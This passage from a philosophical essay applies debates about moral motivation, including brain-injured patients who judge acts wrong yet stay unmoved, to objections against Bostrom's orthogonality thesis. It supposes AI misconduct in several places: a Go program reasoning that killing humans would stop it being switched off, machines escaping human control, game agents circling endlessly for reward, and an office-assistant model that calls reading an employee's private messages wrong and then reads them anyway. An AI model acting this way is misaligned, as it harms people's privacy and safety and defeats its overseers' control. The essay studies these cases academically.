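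Cholbi answered her in *Moral Belief Attribution*, in the same issue of the journal. His demand about conduct looks more defensible than his argument about self-reports, because philosophers have supported it for reasons unrelated to internalism. Schwitzgebel (2017) argues in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that intellectually endorsing a claim is never enough to fully believe it. Someone who sincerely says that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid, but doesn't treat them accordingly, does not fully believe it. On this view, an internalist who questions the patients' beliefs is applying a standard that everyone has to meet, not a special rule for morality.

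This probably doesn't rescue strong internalism, though. The patients have many of the dispositions of someone who believes that stealing is wrong. They say that it is, give reasons for it and draw conclusions from it. *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem* treats moral beliefs as dispositions and "believe" as a vague word, like "bald". On that view, EVR might be a borderline case, where it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that he believes stealing is wrong. That would make him a poor counterexample to internalism, but internalists couldn't confidently say that he lacks the belief either.

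### Whether the patients lack all moral motivation

Kennett and Fine also suspect that EVR's troubles come from a general impairment in decision making rather than a lack of moral motivation. In a passage that Jasser quotes, Eslinger and Damásio report that EVR needed two hours to get ready for work, and that he spent some entire days shaving and washing his hair. He presumably had some wish to go to work, since he spent that long getting ready.

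Roskies replies that expecting a deficit in moral motivation alone reflects a "simplistic and unrealistic picture of externalism." Brain injuries seldom impair only one capacity, and a patient with other impairments can still be a counterexample to internalism.

Roskies is right that a patient could have both a general impairment and a loss of moral motivation, but she needs evidence that EVR had both. Kennett and Fine can object that a general impairment could have kept him from acting on moral motives he still had.

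Leary's more specific alternative, in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, is that when VM patients are deciding what to do, they form weaker judgments about what they ought to do than other people do. On her account, their motivation is correspondingly weaker, and their standing desires for larger and quicker rewards outweigh it. This would save even strong internalism, since the patients would have a little motivation to match their weak judgments.

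EVR's verdicts on the grocery thief and the psychiatrist do not seem faint, since he gave such answers without hesitation. But those verdicts were about other people, and Leary's claim is about a patient's own deliberation. EVR's remark that he still would not know what to do fits her account better.

An example from the philosopher Victor Kumar seems to count against any tight link between how strongly people judge and how strongly they are motivated. Two people can be equally convinced that secret government surveillance is wrong, though one is an activist and the other never does anything about it. Leary can accept this, because people differ in many other ways that affect motivation. She only needs to claim that weakening a given person's judgment would weaken his motivation. But she has difficulty measuring how strongly a patient judges without looking at how he acts. If the only sign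 of a weak judgment is weak motivation, her explanation assumes the connection that Roskies denies.

Jasser thinks the patients, who neglect themselves as well as others, are partly blind to norms, not just indifferent to them, and so may not sincerely judge that they ought to do anything. She calls this condition "anormativity" and proposes that internalists talk about what a person thinks she ought to do all things considered, whether the reasons are moral, prudential or matters of etiquette.

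Her evidence for blindness comes mostly from psychopaths, including the thief who denied ever having committed a violent offense and then mentioned that he "once had to kill someone". She knows of no comparable studies of how VM patients talk. Their self-neglect doesn't show whether they are blind or indifferent, because a man who knows he ought to save money but doesn't care will end up as poor as one who doesn't know it.

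The change of thesis is also a larger concession than Jasser suggests. Someone might judge that morality requires her to repay a loan, but that all things considered she has better uses for the money. Internalism about all-things-considered judgments does not imply that the moral judgment moves her, so she could be completely indifferent to morality without being a counterexample.

### The problem of circularity

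Cholbi defends internalism as the best empirical explanation of why moral beliefs so often lead to action. He adds that our evidence that someone holds a moral belief seems to count as evidence only if we presume that such beliefs motivate. Roskies objects that this is circular. If some motivation is part of the test for moral judgment, every unmotivated patient fails it, and no patient could count against internalism.

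Roskies risks the opposite mistake of requiring too little for a moral judgment. If sensible answers to moral questions were enough, any indifferent person who gave them would refute internalism, and an internalist who thinks judgment takes more would have no reason to accept the result. Roskies's appeal to what the patients believed before their injuries is better because it doesn't depend only on what they say now. But an internalist who follows Tresan, and treats motivation only as a condition for calling a belief "moral", can accept her whole model of the brain and still disagree with her. On this view, a belief that loses its connection to motivation would keep its content but stop counting as a *moral* judgment. The internalist would save internalism as a claim about what to call the belief, but would concede that a person can keep the belief and lose all motivation to act on it.

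Kumar hopes to avoid both mistakes by treating moral judgment as a natural kind, a category whose nature people discover by investigation, as chemists discovered what water is. Psychology would then supply a test for moral judgment that favors neither side. One leading proposal is that people treat moral rules as serious, general in scope and independent of anyone's authority. Kumar applies this test to psychopaths and concludes that their capacity for moral judgment is impaired but not absent. He therefore rejects them as counterexamples to internalism, but he also thinks that internalism cannot explain this impairment.

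His verdict doesn't carry over to VM patients. J.S. would do badly on this test, but none of EVR's five tasks measured the ability it tests. Kumar regards grasp of moral concepts as necessary but not sufficient for moral judgment, so even passing the test wouldn't show that someone makes moral judgments. *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality* raises a more basic doubt about whether first-person moral decision making is a distinct kind. If it isn't, internalists and externalists may have nothing to disagree about.

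Kennett and Fine ended their original chapter by saying that the clinical literature "has not delivered up a single clear-cut example of the amoralist". In *Could there be an empirical test for internalism?* (2008), their rejoinder to Roskies and Smith, they describe the chapter as concluding that the evidence does not undermine internalism. This modest claim leaves open that better evidence might. Yang goes further and argues that experiments can reveal the bodily basis of normative judgment but can't directly refute a theory of it, because such theories concern ideals.

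Yang's conclusion goes too far, because strong internalism is a thesis about every possible agent, and that includes every actual patient. Before anyone tests a patient, an internalist could state which signs, apart from motivation, would convince her that the patient had made an in situ moral judgment. If the patient then showed all of those signs but had no motivation at all, she would have to give up strong internalism or admit that she had been counting motivation as part of the judgment.

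## What the case implies for objections to the orthogonality thesis

Some people expect a very intelligent machine to behave well because it would work out what is right. If internalism is true, they can also explain why the machine would be motivated to act on that conclusion. Their expectation conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, a claim about possible agents that the philosopher Nick Bostrom states in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, a final goal being something it pursues for its own sake. His examples include machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on an island or to make as many paperclips as possible.

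Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and doesn't require the ends to be sensible. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks him irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be brilliant at planning. Bostrom also allows minor exceptions to his thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

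The Humean theory of motivation would protect the orthogonality thesis from the argument that intelligence brings moral beliefs, which bring moral motives, but Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override that motivation. It could also be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, perhaps because it lacks some faculty for fully comprehending moral facts. Or its makers could build it so differently from us that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire.

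The appeal to overriding desires is the easiest of these to accept, because contemporary internalists agree that other motives can outweigh moral ones. Bostrom's thesis could therefore hold even if Roskies is wrong about her patients. If she is right, its defenders can also argue that moral judgment need not motivate at all.

### The objection from moral knowledge

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues that anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis on moral grounds must believe that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels such an agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is skeptical of it. He makes the argument in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) and again in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence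 distinction* (2021).

His requirement about compulsion combines two claims that the debate over Roskies keeps apart, since a person can be motivated to do something and still not do it. Separating them gives an argument with four premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent judges correctly what they require of it.
3. Necessarily, an agent that makes such a judgment is motivated to act on it.
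4. That motivation prevails over the agent's other goals.
5. So a sufficiently intelligent agent acts morally.

Write S(x) for "x is sufficiently intelligent", J(x) for "x correctly judges that it morally ought to φ", M(x) for "x has some motivation to φ" and D(x) for "x does φ". Given that there are moral truths to judge correctly, the argument is a chain:

S(x) → J(x) → M(x) → D(x).

If any arrow fails, intelligence no longer guarantees good conduct.

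Even a sound argument of this kind would not guarantee human survival. Häggström notes that Bostrom, in a later book, raised the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality. A machine that followed it would have strong reasons to convert all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey to show how many specialists accept the objection's philosophical premises. In that survey, 65.35 percent of metaethicists accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 25.88 percent toward anti-realism. On motivation, 41.18 percent favored internalism, 44.80 percent externalism and 16.74 percent something else. These last three figures add up to almost 103 percent, probably because some respondents were counted twice. The full PhilPapers *Survey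 Results* count a respondent who endorses both internalism and externalism toward each. Among the 1,429 philosophers of all specialties who answered the question, 41.01 percent endorsed internalism and 39.33 percent externalism. Excluding those who endorsed both lowers the figures to 38.14 and 36.60 percent, which add up to exactly 100 percent with the 25.26 percent who gave other answers.

These numbers make the objection look more popular than it is. If realism and internalism were independent, about 27 percent of metaethicists would accept both (0.6535 × 0.4118), and the share would be lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to be externalists. The survey question did not distinguish strong internalism from the conditional versions. Opinion has also moved toward externalism. Between 2009 and 2020, internalism fell from 34.91 to 29.63 percent in comparable departments,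 while externalism rose from 29.75 to 33.18 percent, according to the survey's detailed results on moral motivation.

### What each defense of internalism costs the objection

Roskies's patients cast doubt on the step from moral judgment to motivation. Dung gives the psychopath as a possible real amoralist, but the patients suit his purpose better because they learned right from wrong before their injuries, whereas psychopaths may never have fully grasped the difference. Roskies's argument is about people, so applying it to machines requires an inference, though a short one. Strong internalism is a claim about every possible agent. If even one patient refutes it, anyone who still expects moral judgment to motivate a machine needs a reason specific to machines.

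Someone who wants to keep the objection can borrow one of the internalist replies to Roskies, but then has more to prove.

| Reply about the patients | What the objection must then show |
|---|---|
| They do not genuinely judge | Intelligence brings genuine moral judgment, and not only competent moral talk |
| They are practically irrational | Intelligence brings practical rationality |
| They judge weakly and are weakly motivated | A machine's moral motives would defeat its other goals |
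| They have moral motives but cannot organize their conduct | The same |

An internalist who denies that EVR judged stealing wrong has to accept that a man can discuss theft sensibly, give good reasons and do well in a moral judgment interview without making a moral judgment. A machine could presumably do the same. Dung argues that strong internalists are only specifying what counts as a moral judgment. Their view still allows for a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but implies that the declaration was not a genuine moral judgment. Dung remarks that this "is not comforting".

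The objector might answer that a machine without genuine moral judgment has failed to understand something, and that a superintelligent machine wouldn't. Dung replies that the failure is only a lack of motivation and so has nothing to do with intelligence. His reply is convincing for Tresan's view, on which an unmotivated belief keeps its content and loses only the label "moral". It is less convincing for the view, which Dung attributes to Bromwich, that amoralists lack competence with moral terms, since incompetence with a concept sounds like an intellectual failing. But Bostrom can accept that failing too, as long as it leaves the machine's planning intact, which it probably would. To outwit people, a machine would have to know what they consider wrong, but it could do this with inverted-commas judgments, without considering anything wrong itself.

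Smith's conditional internalism allows that an irrational person can make a moral judgment without being motivated by it, so an objector who relies on it has to show that a superintelligent machine could not be irrational in Smith's sense. Suppose a machine believes that a fully rational version of itself would want to protect people, but it wants only paperclips. Smith would say that its desires conflict with its beliefs. But the conflict doesn't stop the machine from making paperclips, so being good at getting what it wants gives it no reason to resolve the conflict. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense therefore doesn't include the rationality that Smith's thesis requires. Dreier's condition of psychological normality helps the objector even less, because there is no reason to expect an artificial mind to meet it.

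Leary suggests that the patients' moral judgments are weak, but this defends strong internalism only if other desires can outweigh the patients' moral motives. An objector to the orthogonality thesis can reply that a superintelligent machine would make moral judgments with great confidence and so have a strong moral motive. That may be true if motivation grows with the strength of the judgment, but a stronger desire could still outweigh that motive, and internalism does not imply that moral motives are stronger than a desire for paperclips.

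The case does the least damage to the internalist objection to the orthogonality thesis if, as Kennett and Fine suspect, EVR had a general impairment in decision making. If he kept his moral motives but could not organize himself to act on them, his conduct is no evidence about a capable machine. But the objector would still need an argument that moral motives outweigh other motives, and most internalists don't claim that they do.

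### A broader notion of intelligence

Opponents of orthogonality can also reject Bostrom's definition of intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this definition is too narrow to support the argument that AI could cause human extinction. That argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They think a machine that escapes control would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, while the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, which serves whatever goal it is given. They therefore consider the argument invalid.

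Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent program for playing Go. Those who fear it suppose it could realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think so broadly could not also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström answers that the program could consider this thought but would assess it by the goal it already has. It would check whether changing its goal would lead to more wins, and would nearly always find that it wouldn't. He admits that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent mind can have a stable goal of this kind, which his opponents deny. Roskies's case would help him here, because a patient who concludes that he ought to act but remains indifferent shows that reaching a moral conclusion need not change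 what someone wants.

Müller and Cannon ask whether moral insight without moral motivation is possible, whether a superintelligent machine could lack motivation, and whether a machine without motivation would be a threat. If Roskies is right, moral insight without moral motivation is possible in humans. The other two questions confuse a lack of moral motivation with a lack of all motivation. On Roskies's account, the patients still want food, company and money, and a machine without moral motivation could still have the goal of winning at Go. Müller and Cannon are right, though, that someone who assumes a lack of moral motivation no longer needs the whole orthogonality thesis. The argument for danger requires only that a superintelligent machine could have harmful goals, which, as Dung notes, may be a weaker claim than the thesis.

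### Whether moral and general learning are entangled

Peter Railton, who rejects internalism, has a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on it. In a passage from 2020 that Dung quotes, he suggests that learning to respond to evidence and to the moral features of a situation may have a common root. If so, moral responsiveness might be a "deep feature" of generally intelligent systems, one that engineers could not easily remove without damaging the rest of the system. He supports this partly by citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Railton's claim is about what is likely, so it is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, but if true it would make the thesis much less alarming.

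Dung replies that Railton has connected intelligence with moral ability, while Bostrom separates intelligence from final goals. A superintelligent machine might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in acting on them. Dung is right if Railton means that being responsive to moral features is noticing them. But if Railton means being guided by them, his claim already concerns motivation, and Dung needs evidence that a system can learn to notice moral features without learning to be guided by them.

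Anderson's two patients with early prefrontal injuries had normal intelligence but childish moral reasoning, which is some evidence that the two can develop separately. But intelligence tests may not measure everything Railton means by general intelligence. EVR scored in the superior range and still ruined his finances. If general intelligence includes the ability to run one's own life, he looks like an example of the wider damage Railton would expect.

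### How far the patients support Bostrom

Refuting the objection from moral knowledge would not prove the orthogonality thesis. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for a narrower version of the thesis and leaves aside the dispute over moral realism. He notes that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, and that theoretical designs such as AIXI, an idealized agent too demanding for any real computer, pursue whatever reward they receive. He argues that anyone who denies the thesis must accept, among other things, that there is some goal for which a human society with strong incentives, huge resources and a million years could not build an efficient agent.

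Dung offers evidence from existing systems, many of which engineers train by reinforcement learning. Such a system learns to maximize a reward that the engineers specify, which can be as simple as the score in a video game. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle indefinitely because doing so earned points. Dung leaves open whether an arbitrary reward could also produce the full range of abilities that a superintelligent machine would need. Still, the objection could be wrong without Bostrom being entirely right. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, describes an intermediate possibility in which intelligent machines that revise their goals end up with one of a limited number of goals.

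Other objections don't involve moral judgment. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that these values help them focus on what is relevant. He says an intelligence without these values would face more possibilities than any computer could evaluate. Roskies's patients have no bearing on this argument. However, Heylighen also thinks that language models take their goals from users' prompts. This weakens his argument, because it seems to let a user give an intelligent system a harmful goal.

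On Roskies's model, the link between moral judgment and motivation is contingent but dependable in most people, and engineers might build an equally dependable link into a machine. Bostrom claims only that combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, without saying which are likely. Roskies's case gives no reason to expect amoral machines. It does mean that a machine's intelligence alone would not guarantee good conduct, which would depend on how people built and trained the machine.

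The patients are also poor models of the machine Bostrom has in mind. A paperclip maximizer pursues a bizarre goal with great skill, but EVR pursued ordinary human goals badly. His case might show that judgment and motivation can separate in a damaged brain, but not that they can separate in an agent that plans well, and planning well is much of what Bostrom means by intelligence.

Highly capable people who behaved terribly fill only part of this gap. Armstrong mentions Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with mail bombs, and Shirō Ishii, a scientist who directed Japan's wartime biological weapons experiments on prisoners. But they may have thought their actions were justified, in which case they were not amoralists.

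### Language models that call an act wrong

The dispute about sincere judgment also arises for today's language models. Suppose a model working as an office assistant writes that it would be wrong to read an employee's private messages, and then reads them because that helps it finish a task. An externalist could say that the model judged the act wrong and didn't care. An internalist could say that it cared a little but cared more about finishing its task, or that it never made a moral judgment and only produced the words people usually write about privacy.

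Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, gives a reason to think that the model made no such judgment. Lu argues that current language models do not reason morally, because they predict the next word and cannot work out for themselves which principles to follow. The point about prediction proves too much, since it would equally imply that these models cannot reason about mathematics. It also fits badly with Lu's view of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Lu credits AlphaGo with insight into the game even though it chooses moves by calculating its chances of winning. If what a system can do matters more than how it does it, language models should also be judged mainly by what they can do.

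Lu also holds that a machine has an ethics of its own only if it intends to do what is right. By that standard, a machine that reasoned perfectly about morality but was indifferent to it would not have one. This is a reasonable definition of having an ethics, but using it to decide whether the machine makes moral judgments would assume internalism.

Roskies's best argument that her patients are sincere is that they had moral convictions before their injuries. This argument does not apply to the office assistant, because a language model learns its moral vocabulary from human writing and may never have had such convictions. In that respect it may be closer to the patients injured in infancy, though it answers moral questions much better than they do.

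Language models are much easier to test than patients, however. Researchers can ask a model mid-task whether it ought to take its next step, and then see what it does. They can also vary how much the model gives up by doing the right thing, as in the modified money game, and repeat the test thousands of times. A model that read the private messages just as often when it gained nothing from doing so would appear to be indifferent.

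The closest machine parallel to EVR would be a model that used to act on its moral judgments but, after further training on something else, gave the same judgments and reasons without acting on them. An internalist could still say that the retraining had turned the model's judgments into mere words, but she would then have to explain how it did so without changing any of the model's answers.
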